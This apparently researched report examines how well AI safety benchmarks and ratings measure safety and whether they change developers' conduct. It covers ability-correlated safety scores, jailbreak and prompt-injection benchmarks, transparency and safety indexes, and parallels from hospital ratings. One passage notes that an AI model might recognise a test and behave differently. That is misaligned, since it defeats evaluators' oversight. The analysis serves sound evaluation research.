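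Some answers are neither clearly safe nor clearly violations. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined 715,312 answers from 26 small models and found that rankings shifted substantially depending on how ambiguous results were treated. Suppose 3% of Heron's answers are violations and 4% are unclear, while a rival has 5% and 1%. Heron has the lower violation rate (3% against 5%) if the rater counts unclear answers as safe, but the higher one (7% against 6%) if it counts them as violations.

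### When a safety score mostly measures ability

Even a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. They took 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used the weighted combination of test scores that varied most between the models as a single ability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' ability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. A value of 1 means the two scores put the models in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

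| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
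| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS was as closely correlated with ability as most ability tests were. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked ability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

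The choice of formula can determine whether a score measures calibration alone or also reflects accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also includes a term for uncertainty, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. On a large knowledge test, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores, but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

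When a benchmark's safety scores correlate highly with capability, a buyer who already knows how capable the models are learns little more from those scores. The benchmark may still measure safety, since better medical knowledge really can prevent a wrong dose. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random numbers would also have one. The 26 models ranged from very weak to among the best open models of early 2024. The same benchmarks might track ability less closely among today's leading models, which are much closer in ability.

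Later studies confirm that the correlation between safety scores and general ability depends on the benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models acting as agents are to use dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general quality. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's work from unsafe ones. Models' scores on a standard knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with their average accuracy across safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 with their accuracy on the safe records alone.

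A worse problem with R-Judge's official score is that a program that always answers "unsafe" outscores five of the 21 real models, even though those models could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. The score is an F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. The program catches every unsafe record, and since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, 52.7% of its verdicts are right, which gives it an F1 of 0.69.

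### Whether tests with the same name agree

If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They later dropped eight benchmarks because of formatting problems or because the models' scores were too close together. Ability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed. Safety benchmarks that shared a label of bias, refusal or detection of unsafe content often had correlations with each other near zero, and some of the correlations were negative.

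Scores on the bias benchmark BBQ may partly reflect reasoning ability. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report with a new model.

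The scoring method also mattered, sometimes more than the subject. Multiple-choice refusal tests ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal tests with written answers. Using a language model as judge was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than sharing a subject was. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement isn't proof of bad tests, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things. Random error also weakens any correlation, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

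Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found more agreement in a narrower area. Scores on two benchmarks of plainly harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89. But a single trait explained only 47% of the differences between models across eight benchmarks, compared with 77% for three traits. Two benchmarks that define one of the three, "contextual harm", are also the only two scored by searching answers for set phrases. Given Desai and colleagues' findings, that trait may partly reflect the scoring method.

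*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from Ren and colleagues and found that most of the benchmarks that don't track ability barely correlate with each other either. The exception was a group of three jailbreak tests. So if a rater removes general ability from a safety score, what remains may not be a single property that can be graded.

### BenchRisk's list of what can go wrong

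BenchRisk, the framework that ranked AILuminate first, scores benchmarks on the precautions their makers have taken. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) compiled BenchRisk's list of 57 failures from benchmarks' public documentation, along with 196 possible remedies. The failures include defining a task too broadly for the benchmark to cover, letting language models write the questions, and publishing scores without a measure of uncertainty.

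BenchRisk gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and assumes it will happen unless the benchmark's makers have taken steps against it. Letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. MLCommons restricts such runs of AILuminate, and the BenchRisk team judged this cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points and converts them to a scale on which 100 means the makers have dealt with every known risk.

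| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Coverage | Consistency | Clarity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI (private version) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 |

Most benchmarks have low longevity because academics publish the questions so that others can repeat the work, and developers can then train on them. McGregor and colleagues accept that this openness is good for research, but they object to using such benchmarks for decisions they weren't built to support.

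BenchRisk's scores are best treated as a checklist of precautions. BBQ scores above average for correctness, even though its accuracy figure tracks reasoning more closely than bias. The severity ratings are expert guesses, and when five of the framework's authors separately assessed BBQ, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 remedies. AILuminate and two other benchmarks each share an author with BenchRisk. McGregor and colleagues also plan to let benchmark makers score their own benchmarks without having to supply evidence, which would give BenchRisk the same weakness as any rating based on a company's own statements.

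### Why a crash test might not have an AI equivalent

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that no precaution of this kind can make an AI test work like a car's crash test. American regulators crash cars at about 56 km/h. We know from physics that the result also applies at lower speeds, because the car decelerates less and the force on it is smaller. One crash therefore gives information about many crashes that nobody has staged. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a neural network turns a request into an answer, so nobody can say which untested requests resemble the tested ones.

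Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe one does, the toy could pass by refusing any request that contains "help". It could then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without using that word. They conclude that a benchmark of any size might fail to indicate future behaviour, and they would require human oversight wherever AI makes high-risk decisions.

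The conclusion is too strong, because a random sample can support a prediction without a theory of causes. A pollster can estimate an election result without knowing why people vote the way they do. If the toy's testers drew requests at random from those that children make, dangerous requests without the word "help" would appear about as often in the test as in normal use, and the toy would fail. Drug trials also rely heavily on sampling patients, and Stanovsky and colleagues concede that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. They reply that regulators at least use the best causal theory available, whereas deep learning has none.

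AI ratings rely on sampling, which has limits that the physics behind crash tests doesn't. Results apply only to the population that the sample represents, and AILuminate's prompts come from paid suppliers, not from records of real users. Sampling also can't predict how a model will fare against an attacker, who looks for the rare request that works. Ruling out rare disasters takes a very large number of tests. A model that passes n random tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests would take about three million tests without a failure. An AI model might also recognise a test and behave differently, which a car can't do.

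Crash tests also generalize less than the argument suggests. A frontal crash at 56 km/h is good evidence about slower frontal crashes but not about side impacts, which testers have to stage separately. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, recommends borrowing established methods from safety engineering. A rater can't offer the kind of guarantee that Stanovsky and colleagues have in mind, but it can estimate a failure rate for a stated kind of use if its prompts resemble that use.

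### Why raters disagree about the same developer

Raters of companies' environmental and social conduct have the same difficulty, and researchers have studied them in more detail. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six such raters and found correlations between their scores of 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. They divided the disagreement into differences in the subjects raters cover (scope), the indicators they use to assess the same subject (measurement), and the importance they give each subject (weights).

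Suppose one rater gives Larch 80 for refusals and 40 for its whistleblowing policy, and averages them to get 60. A second rater uses a harder refusal test and gives Larch 50 for refusals, 40 for its whistleblowing policy and 20 for privacy. It counts refusals for half the total and the other two subjects for a quarter each, so its overall score is 40. If the first rater adopted the harder test, its score would fall by 15 points. Adding privacy with equal weights would then lower the score by another 8.3, and adopting the second rater's weights would raise it by 3.3. These amounts depend somewhat on the order of the changes.

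Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement among the sustainability raters, differences in scope for 38% and differences in weights for only 6%. Berg and colleagues also found that raters who thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher on individual subjects. The same might happen on a panel like the Future of Life Institute's.

Nobody appears to have made the same calculation for AI raters, but differences in scope can reverse a ranking. The next table shows each developer's average across the model scores that Wang and colleagues published. All the models were released in 2024 or 2025, and a higher score means a safer model.

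| Developer (models) | AgentHarm: not carrying out harmful tasks | InjecAgent: ignoring planted instructions | R-Judge: telling safe from unsafe records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Meta (3) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI (6) | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Mistral (3) | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A rater who used only AgentHarm would put Meta well ahead of OpenAI, while one who used only InjecAgent would put Meta last. Neither result is wrong, because the tests cover different dangers. Even a score on a single test can be hard to interpret. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model can look safe because it is unable to finish. This may have helped the smallest of Meta's three models get the best score of all 18 models compared.

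Measurement seems to matter too. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute used nearly the same indicators to rate safety frameworks but ranked Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. Harsher marking by one rater could not by itself reverse the order, so the raters must have read the documents differently, weighted the indicators differently or assessed different versions. If AI ratings resemble sustainability ratings, buyers should worry less about the weights and ask what the rater tested and how.

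Small numbers of models also make apparent patterns unreliable. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between AgentHarm and one of R-Judge's measures across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Comparing two raters across nine companies could be just as misleading.

### What raters can measure now

Refusal of plainly harmful requests is the best candidate for a public grade. People largely agree on the right answer, one exchange is enough to test it, and a rater can run thousands of prompts. Independent benchmarks can also agree closely, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do. The grade should also include how often the model refuses harmless requests, because stricter models tend to refuse more of them. It should also come with a margin of error and a comparison of the automated judge's decisions with people's.

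Raters can measure dangerous knowledge fairly well too, because exam questions have answer keys and don't need a judge. But a high score indicates a hazard, and it doesn't show whether the model would share that knowledge. Raters can also easily check whether a company has published a particular commitment, but they can't easily tell whether the company will keep it.

Resistance to attack is harder to grade. A test can show that known attacks succeed, but a clean result covers only the attacks that the rater tried. Bias doesn't yet suit a single grade, because the existing tests disagree too much. Overall safety doesn't suit one either. Li and colleagues compared three models that gave unsafe answers to between 18.6% and 20.9% of prompts overall, but their rates on radiological and nuclear topics ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. A buyer worried about those topics would learn little from the overall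 rate.

Ratings are least trustworthy for a model's conduct in long autonomous work. Each trial takes many steps, so tests are small. Wang and colleagues ran AgentHarm with 44 basic tasks, and if each were pass or fail, a model that passed half of them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Judging is also harder, because the harm may lie in one step of a long record, and R-Judge shows that many models are poor at spotting it. The result also depends on the tools and permissions that a customer gives the agent, which the rater can't know in advance.

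The failures that matter most may also be rare. If an agent finished 100 long tasks without doing anything dangerous, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a company that gave it 1,000 tasks a day would see about 30 dangerous acts daily. Raters can usefully publish what an agent did on particular tasks with particular tools, but they don't yet have enough evidence to give its conduct a single grade.

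## Records of rated companies: did AI developers change?

A score with known flaws could still push developers to improve. The best evidence comes from three cases in which raters published results about the same AI companies more than once: audits of face-analysis software from 2018 to 2020, the Foundation Model Transparency Index from 2023 to 2025, and the AI Safety Index up to summer 2026. Some companies responded in each case, most clearly by making narrow changes, such as fixing a fault that an auditor had measured or publishing facts requested in a questionnaire. There is little evidence that a rating made any company safer or more open overall, but the records are too weak to rule it out.

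### Audits of face-analysis software

In 2018, Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. It used photographs of members of six national parliaments and published results for IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii by name. All three programs made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

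Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

The technology was advancing quickly, so these companies might have improved anyway. Raji and Buolamwini therefore tested Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 23%. Both companies also had clearly higher overall error rates than the three Gender Shades had named. General progress in the field can't easily explain that difference.

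The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs before, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. Five companies is also a small sample. Even if naming had no effect and Gender Shades had picked its three companies at random, they would have been the best three one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three companies from five. The companies could also have tuned their programs to the benchmark, since the second test used the same photographs as the first.

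*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019, months after Amazon's poor results had become public. It used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, divided equally among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups each program handled best and worst.

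| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Auditors had already published results on how well Microsoft's and Amazon's systems guessed gender, but not Clarifai's. Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on that task, while Clarifai had a gap of 19 points. Amazon provides the most persuasive evidence of change because it did badly before auditors named it and well afterwards, although the two tests used different photographs.

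Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points on age, which the earlier audits hadn't covered, and did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public.

The evidence for "only" is weaker than the table suggests. Age is much harder to guess than gender. Microsoft's program was right about gender 99.9% of the time, which leaves almost no room for a gap, but it was right about age only 74% of the time, even with an eight-year margin. Amazon also had a small gap on finding faces, which Gender Shades hadn't tested. Nobody knows how large the age gaps were before 2018, so they could have been shrinking too. The table does show that nearly eliminating the gap in guessing gender did not bring age guessing close to the same standard.

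These audits probably worked as well as they did because they measured one specific fault and broke the results down by group. An engineer at IBM could see which faces the program got wrong and look for more training photographs of similar people.

A narrow audit can also lead companies to put effort into a task that some people would rather they dropped. Raji and colleagues point out that software that guesses gender can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that they still struggled to understand the audits' real-world impact.

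### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large AI models that companies adapt for many uses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, scores developers of these models on how much they tell the public. It has 100 one-point indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data or the people it has hired to test for risks.

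| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that wrote their own reports | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

In the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored companies on the same indicators about six months later, but the researchers asked each company to submit a report, which they then published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) records that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the 2024 reports. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points.

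This is strong evidence that a rating can change what companies publish, because the companies wrote the reports for the Index. The new facts varied in value. Several companies disclosed for the first time how much computation they used to train their models, which outsiders find hard to estimate. Others earned points by stating that they did not use human labour to create training data.

The 2024 average also overstates the industry's performance, because it covers only companies that agreed to take part. The researchers approached 19 companies, and five did not submit reports. If those five had scored 30 each, the average for all 19 would have been about 51 instead of 58.

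#### Why the fall in 2025 is smaller than it looks

Much of the drop from 58 to 41 came from changes in which companies the researchers scored, rather than from companies becoming more secretive. Several high scorers left the Index, and four companies joined it with scores between 14 and 32. The nine companies in both editions lost about six points on average.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
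| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

Anthropic and Mistral did not write their own reports in 2025, so the researchers wrote them. The other seven companies in the table wrote their own both times. Their average score fell by less than two points, although IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29.

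Many of the new indicators are also stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points, so some of the six-point fall may reflect the harder test.

Some companies became more secretive about particular facts. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and it also stopped publishing the energy use and carbon emissions of its training. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider. Meta still named the chips it had used but no longer said how many. A company can decide again what to disclose with each new model, so a disclosure made for one edition may not be repeated in the next.

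#### How much a score depends on the company's effort

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those that left the researchers to write them averaged 25. Part of this difference arises because a company can reveal facts that no outsider could find. But companies that write reports also seem to be somewhat more open in general. On six indicators that depend on public material, such as terms of use, they averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the rest.

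Companies could also respond to their draft scores by correcting the record or disclosing more. This raised scores by almost ten points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company that can spare staff to answer the researchers therefore has a considerable advantage.

Effort of this kind isn't necessarily gaming, because the public learns a fact even if a company publishes it only to earn a point. IBM, for example, disclosed that one of its Granite models had cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. But the effort makes changes in scores over time hard to interpret. Mistral lost 37 points after it stopped writing its own report, but the scored model had also changed from one that anyone could download to one that Mistral kept private. The two totals don't show how much each change contributed.

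The share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses.

#### Why the largest developers score alike

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. They belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of advanced AI. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Developers in the economic models stop just past a threshold for a similar reason.

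The five companies could also have reached similar scores even if the Index had little influence on them. Copyright lawsuits give them all a reason to hide their training data, and they treat their use of computing power as a trade secret. They can afford large policy teams, and the rules these teams publish for users earn points. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the companies coordinate their disclosures through the Forum.

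IBM earned every point for training data and computing, so companies still have some choice despite legal and commercial pressure. Fear of a low rank doesn't motivate every company, since xAI scored only 14. If that fear does matter, a large developer that drops in the ranking should try to recover in the next edition. Meta would be a good case to watch because it had the top score among these five in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

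The researchers do not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. The EU's AI Act will complicate comparisons between the next edition and earlier ones. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties for non-compliance from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected this requirement to raise scores, and they had aligned their indicators with the official template for the summary. Companies might therefore score higher on training data only because they obeyed the law.

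### Successive grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) AI Safety Index is now in its fourth edition. A panel of experts grades companies using documents, news, benchmark results and a company survey. The table compares the latest two sets of scores and shows which companies answered the last three surveys. FLI's page on survey engagement (2025) covers the oldest of those surveys.

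| Company | Score, winter 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Survey, summer 2025 | Survey, winter 2025 | Survey, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | Not rated | No | No |
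| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | No | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | Not rated | Not rated | No |

The top three companies' scores barely changed. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because it lost 0.03 points, which is far too little to indicate a change in its conduct.

Meta was the only company whose score rose. It climbed from sixth place to fourth, but its old score would also have placed it fourth, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below 1.10.

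The panel may have marked more strictly in the summer. Two of the eight reviewers had left and one had joined, and FLI had added indicators for safety incidents and military use. If five reviewers graded every company in every domain, and a newcomer who marked a full letter lower replaced one of them, every score would fall by up to 0.2 points. The seven other companies in both editions fell by an average of 0.22, so a stricter panel could explain much of the general decline. It can't explain Meta's rise, which looks more impressive given that the others fell.

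Meta improved most in information sharing, where its grade rose from D- to D+. This contributed roughly 0.1 of its 0.22-point gain. FLI had recommended in the winter that Meta answer the survey, and Meta then did so for the first time in these three editions. Answering is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, and the answers also give reviewers evidence on whistleblowing and outside testing. Some of Meta's gain may therefore come from cooperating with the rater.

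Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, and its grade for frameworks rose from D+ to C-. But its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. One reviewer cited child safety problems that had led to a $375 million jury finding. The new indicator for incidents may have given such problems more weight. Meta's higher overall score therefore reflects better documents and more answers.

xAI did not answer the survey in 2026, for the first time since the Index began. Its grade for information sharing fell from C to D, which accounts for about a third of its total loss, and its governance grade fell from D to F. But silence can't be the whole explanation. The Future of Life Institute also records criticism of large gaps in xAI's risk tests. DeepSeek lost slightly more than xAI even though it had never answered, while Z.ai lost 0.24 points despite answering all three surveys.

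#### Weaker promises and better grades

While FLI was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what other companies did. Under its newer framework, it would consider a pause, depending on its competitors. One reviewer judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

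Even so, the grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- for Anthropic and from D+ to C- for Meta. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. The reviewers credited Anthropic with clear definitions, a responsible officer and outside reviews of its risk reports. These are real merits, but they burden a company much less than a pause would. A reader who looked only at Anthropic's framework grade would conclude that its commitments had become stronger.

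Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. The grades did not prevent the retreat. They might have slowed it or led the companies to keep more of their related commitments, but nobody can observe what the same companies would have done without a rating.

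### Other explanations for the changes

The face-analysis audits provide the best documented link between a published result and a company's decision. Raji and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon released new versions of their software in response to the audits. Wan and colleagues report that companies set up internal processes to prepare their transparency reports. Both accounts come from researchers who worked on the ratings and have some incentive to believe that their work mattered. FLI credits most of the companies with particular improvements but generally doesn't attribute them to the Index.

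A company's own explanation wouldn't establish whether a rating caused a change either. A company that had already planned an improvement might credit the rater to earn goodwill, and one that acted because of a bad grade might call the change its own idea. Dated internal documents would be better evidence, especially if they showed managers approving work they had previously rejected.

New laws, rather than ratings, could plausibly explain the recent changes in safety documents. FLI notes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It lists Google DeepMind's new coverage of manipulation as progress, but Wan and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same risk. Anthropic told FLI about its whistleblowing policy in 2025 and had published it by mid-2026. FLI's questions may have helped, but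 California had meanwhile passed SB 53, an AI safety law that protects whistleblowers.

A rating can also influence the law. According to Wan and colleagues, the first Transparency Index informed the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. If so, some disclosures that the law now requires are partly an effect of the rating, and a study that excluded all legally required disclosures would underestimate the rating's effect. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, FLI's president, blamed the poor grades of 2025 on a lack of regulation. This suggests that he doesn't expect reputational pressure to be enough by itself.

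Competition can push companies toward or away from the behavior that ratings reward. The three highest scorers on transparency in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) mainly sell to other businesses, which may want to know about a model's training data before they build on it, so these companies might have disclosed a good deal without an index. But Amazon also sells to businesses, and it scored only 39. Competition also helps explain the weaker promises to pause. A company that stopped while its rivals continued could lose customers and staff, which would probably hurt it more than a lower grade.

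The rival explanations apply least to the face-analysis audits, because Raji and Buolamwini retested the companies within months, on the same benchmark, and compared them with other companies in the same market. The two newer records cover longer periods in which the laws, the products and the raters' methods all changed.

### What a convincing test would need

Raters could remove some of these doubts with little work. FLI could mix the evidence from two editions, hide the dates and company names where possible, and ask one panel to grade everything. The Transparency Index could apply its 2025 indicators to the reports that companies wrote in 2024. Either exercise would separate changes in the companies from changes in the grading, but it would not show why a company had changed.

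To find out whether publishing ratings changes what companies do, a rater would need to measure companies before it published anything and then choose at random which results to publish. There are only about ten large developers, so an experiment that chose among companies would be small. Companies whose results were withheld would also read the published ones and might react to them.

The rater could instead randomize which hazards' results it publishes. Suppose it tests ten companies' models, including the imaginary chat model Heron, on 20 hazards each. For each model, it publishes the results for ten hazards drawn at random and withholds the rest. Six months later, it tests all 20 again with new prompts. Heron's average violation rate has fallen from 3% to 1% on the published hazards and from 3% to 2.5% on the others. A new law or a better underlying model should improve both sets about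 equally, so the extra 1.5-point drop on the published hazards is an estimate of the effect of publication. The rater would need to see a similar difference across most of the ten models before trusting that estimate.

This design would also show whether the benefits were limited to the published hazards. If the violation rate on the unpublished hazards had risen to 4%, Larch, Heron's developer, might have moved its engineers away from them, as the multitask model predicts. If Larch's repairs had helped with every hazard, the published and unpublished sets would both have improved, and comparing them would understate the effect. To detect that, the rater would have to delay publishing anything about a few randomly chosen companies and compare the rest with them.

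Keeping a dangerous weakness secret for six months would be hard to defend. The rater could instead tell each company privately about all 20 hazards and publish only ten. Larch would then know about every hazard, so any difference between the published and unpublished hazards would come from publicity, not from the information itself.

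## Evidence from ratings of hospitals, cars and restaurants

Older industries offer better evidence about ratings than AI does, because they contain many similar organisations, some rated and some not. Hundreds of hospitals do much the same work, and governments have often introduced a rating in one place but not another. Hospitals, police and insurers also record deaths and injuries whether or not anyone publishes a grade, so researchers can check whether better scores came with less harm.

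Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a rated group with the change in an unrated one. Suppose complications fall from 10% to 6% of patients in rated hospitals, and from 10% to 8% in unrated ones. Better drugs or more money presumably explain the fall in the unrated hospitals, so only two of the four percentage points are attributed to the rating. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rating, and a famous result about restaurants probably failed that condition.

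### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care together, published a report on deaths and complications at 24 hospitals in and around Madison, Wisconsin. The report ranked the hospitals by performance and was distributed with the local newspaper. In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) built an experiment around this report by randomly assigning the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own results or no report.

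Obstetrics had the widest spread of scores. The first two rows of the table come from a survey nine months after the report, and the others come from the follow-up by Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of obstetric improvement efforts, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low scorers trying to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
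| Hospitals with low scores at the start | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| Share of these with low scores two years later | 1 in 8 | Two thirds | Almost two thirds |

The low-scoring hospitals that received private reports knew as much about their own obstetric results as those in the public report, but far fewer of them acted on them. This suggests that publicity had an effect beyond that of the information itself.

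Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift of patients away from hospitals that scored poorly in a public report. Only 4% of people who had seen the report used it soon afterwards to choose or recommend a hospital, though many could still name the poor performers two years later. Hospital managers had correctly expected the report to affect their hospitals' public image but not their market share. However, most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so switching hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors too.

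The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers did not choose the 24 public-report hospitals at random, and those hospitals may have responded because the Alliance was a customer. Only eight of them were low scorers. In an analysis that allowed for hospital size, hospitals with no report improved least, and those with private reports improved as much as those in the public report, mainly because one large hospital in the public group got worse. Leaving out that hospital restores the advantage of publicity, but this result is fragile because it depends on excluding a single hospital.

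Some of the improvement might also have come from changes in how hospitals coded their records rather than from better care. Hibbard and colleagues asked hospitals in the public report how their scores would rise, and 15% expected the rise to come only from coding changes.

### Heart surgeons and the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, since more patients will die at a hospital that takes the hardest cases. But surgeons can see signs of risk that the states' data don't include.

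Suppose a hospital operates on 90 moderately ill patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 very ill ones, of whom 12% die. On average, three of the 100 die. If the hospital turns the very ill patients away, its death rate falls to 2% even though its surgeons are no better. If 20% of the very ill die without surgery, an average of 3.8 of the original 100 patients die instead of three.

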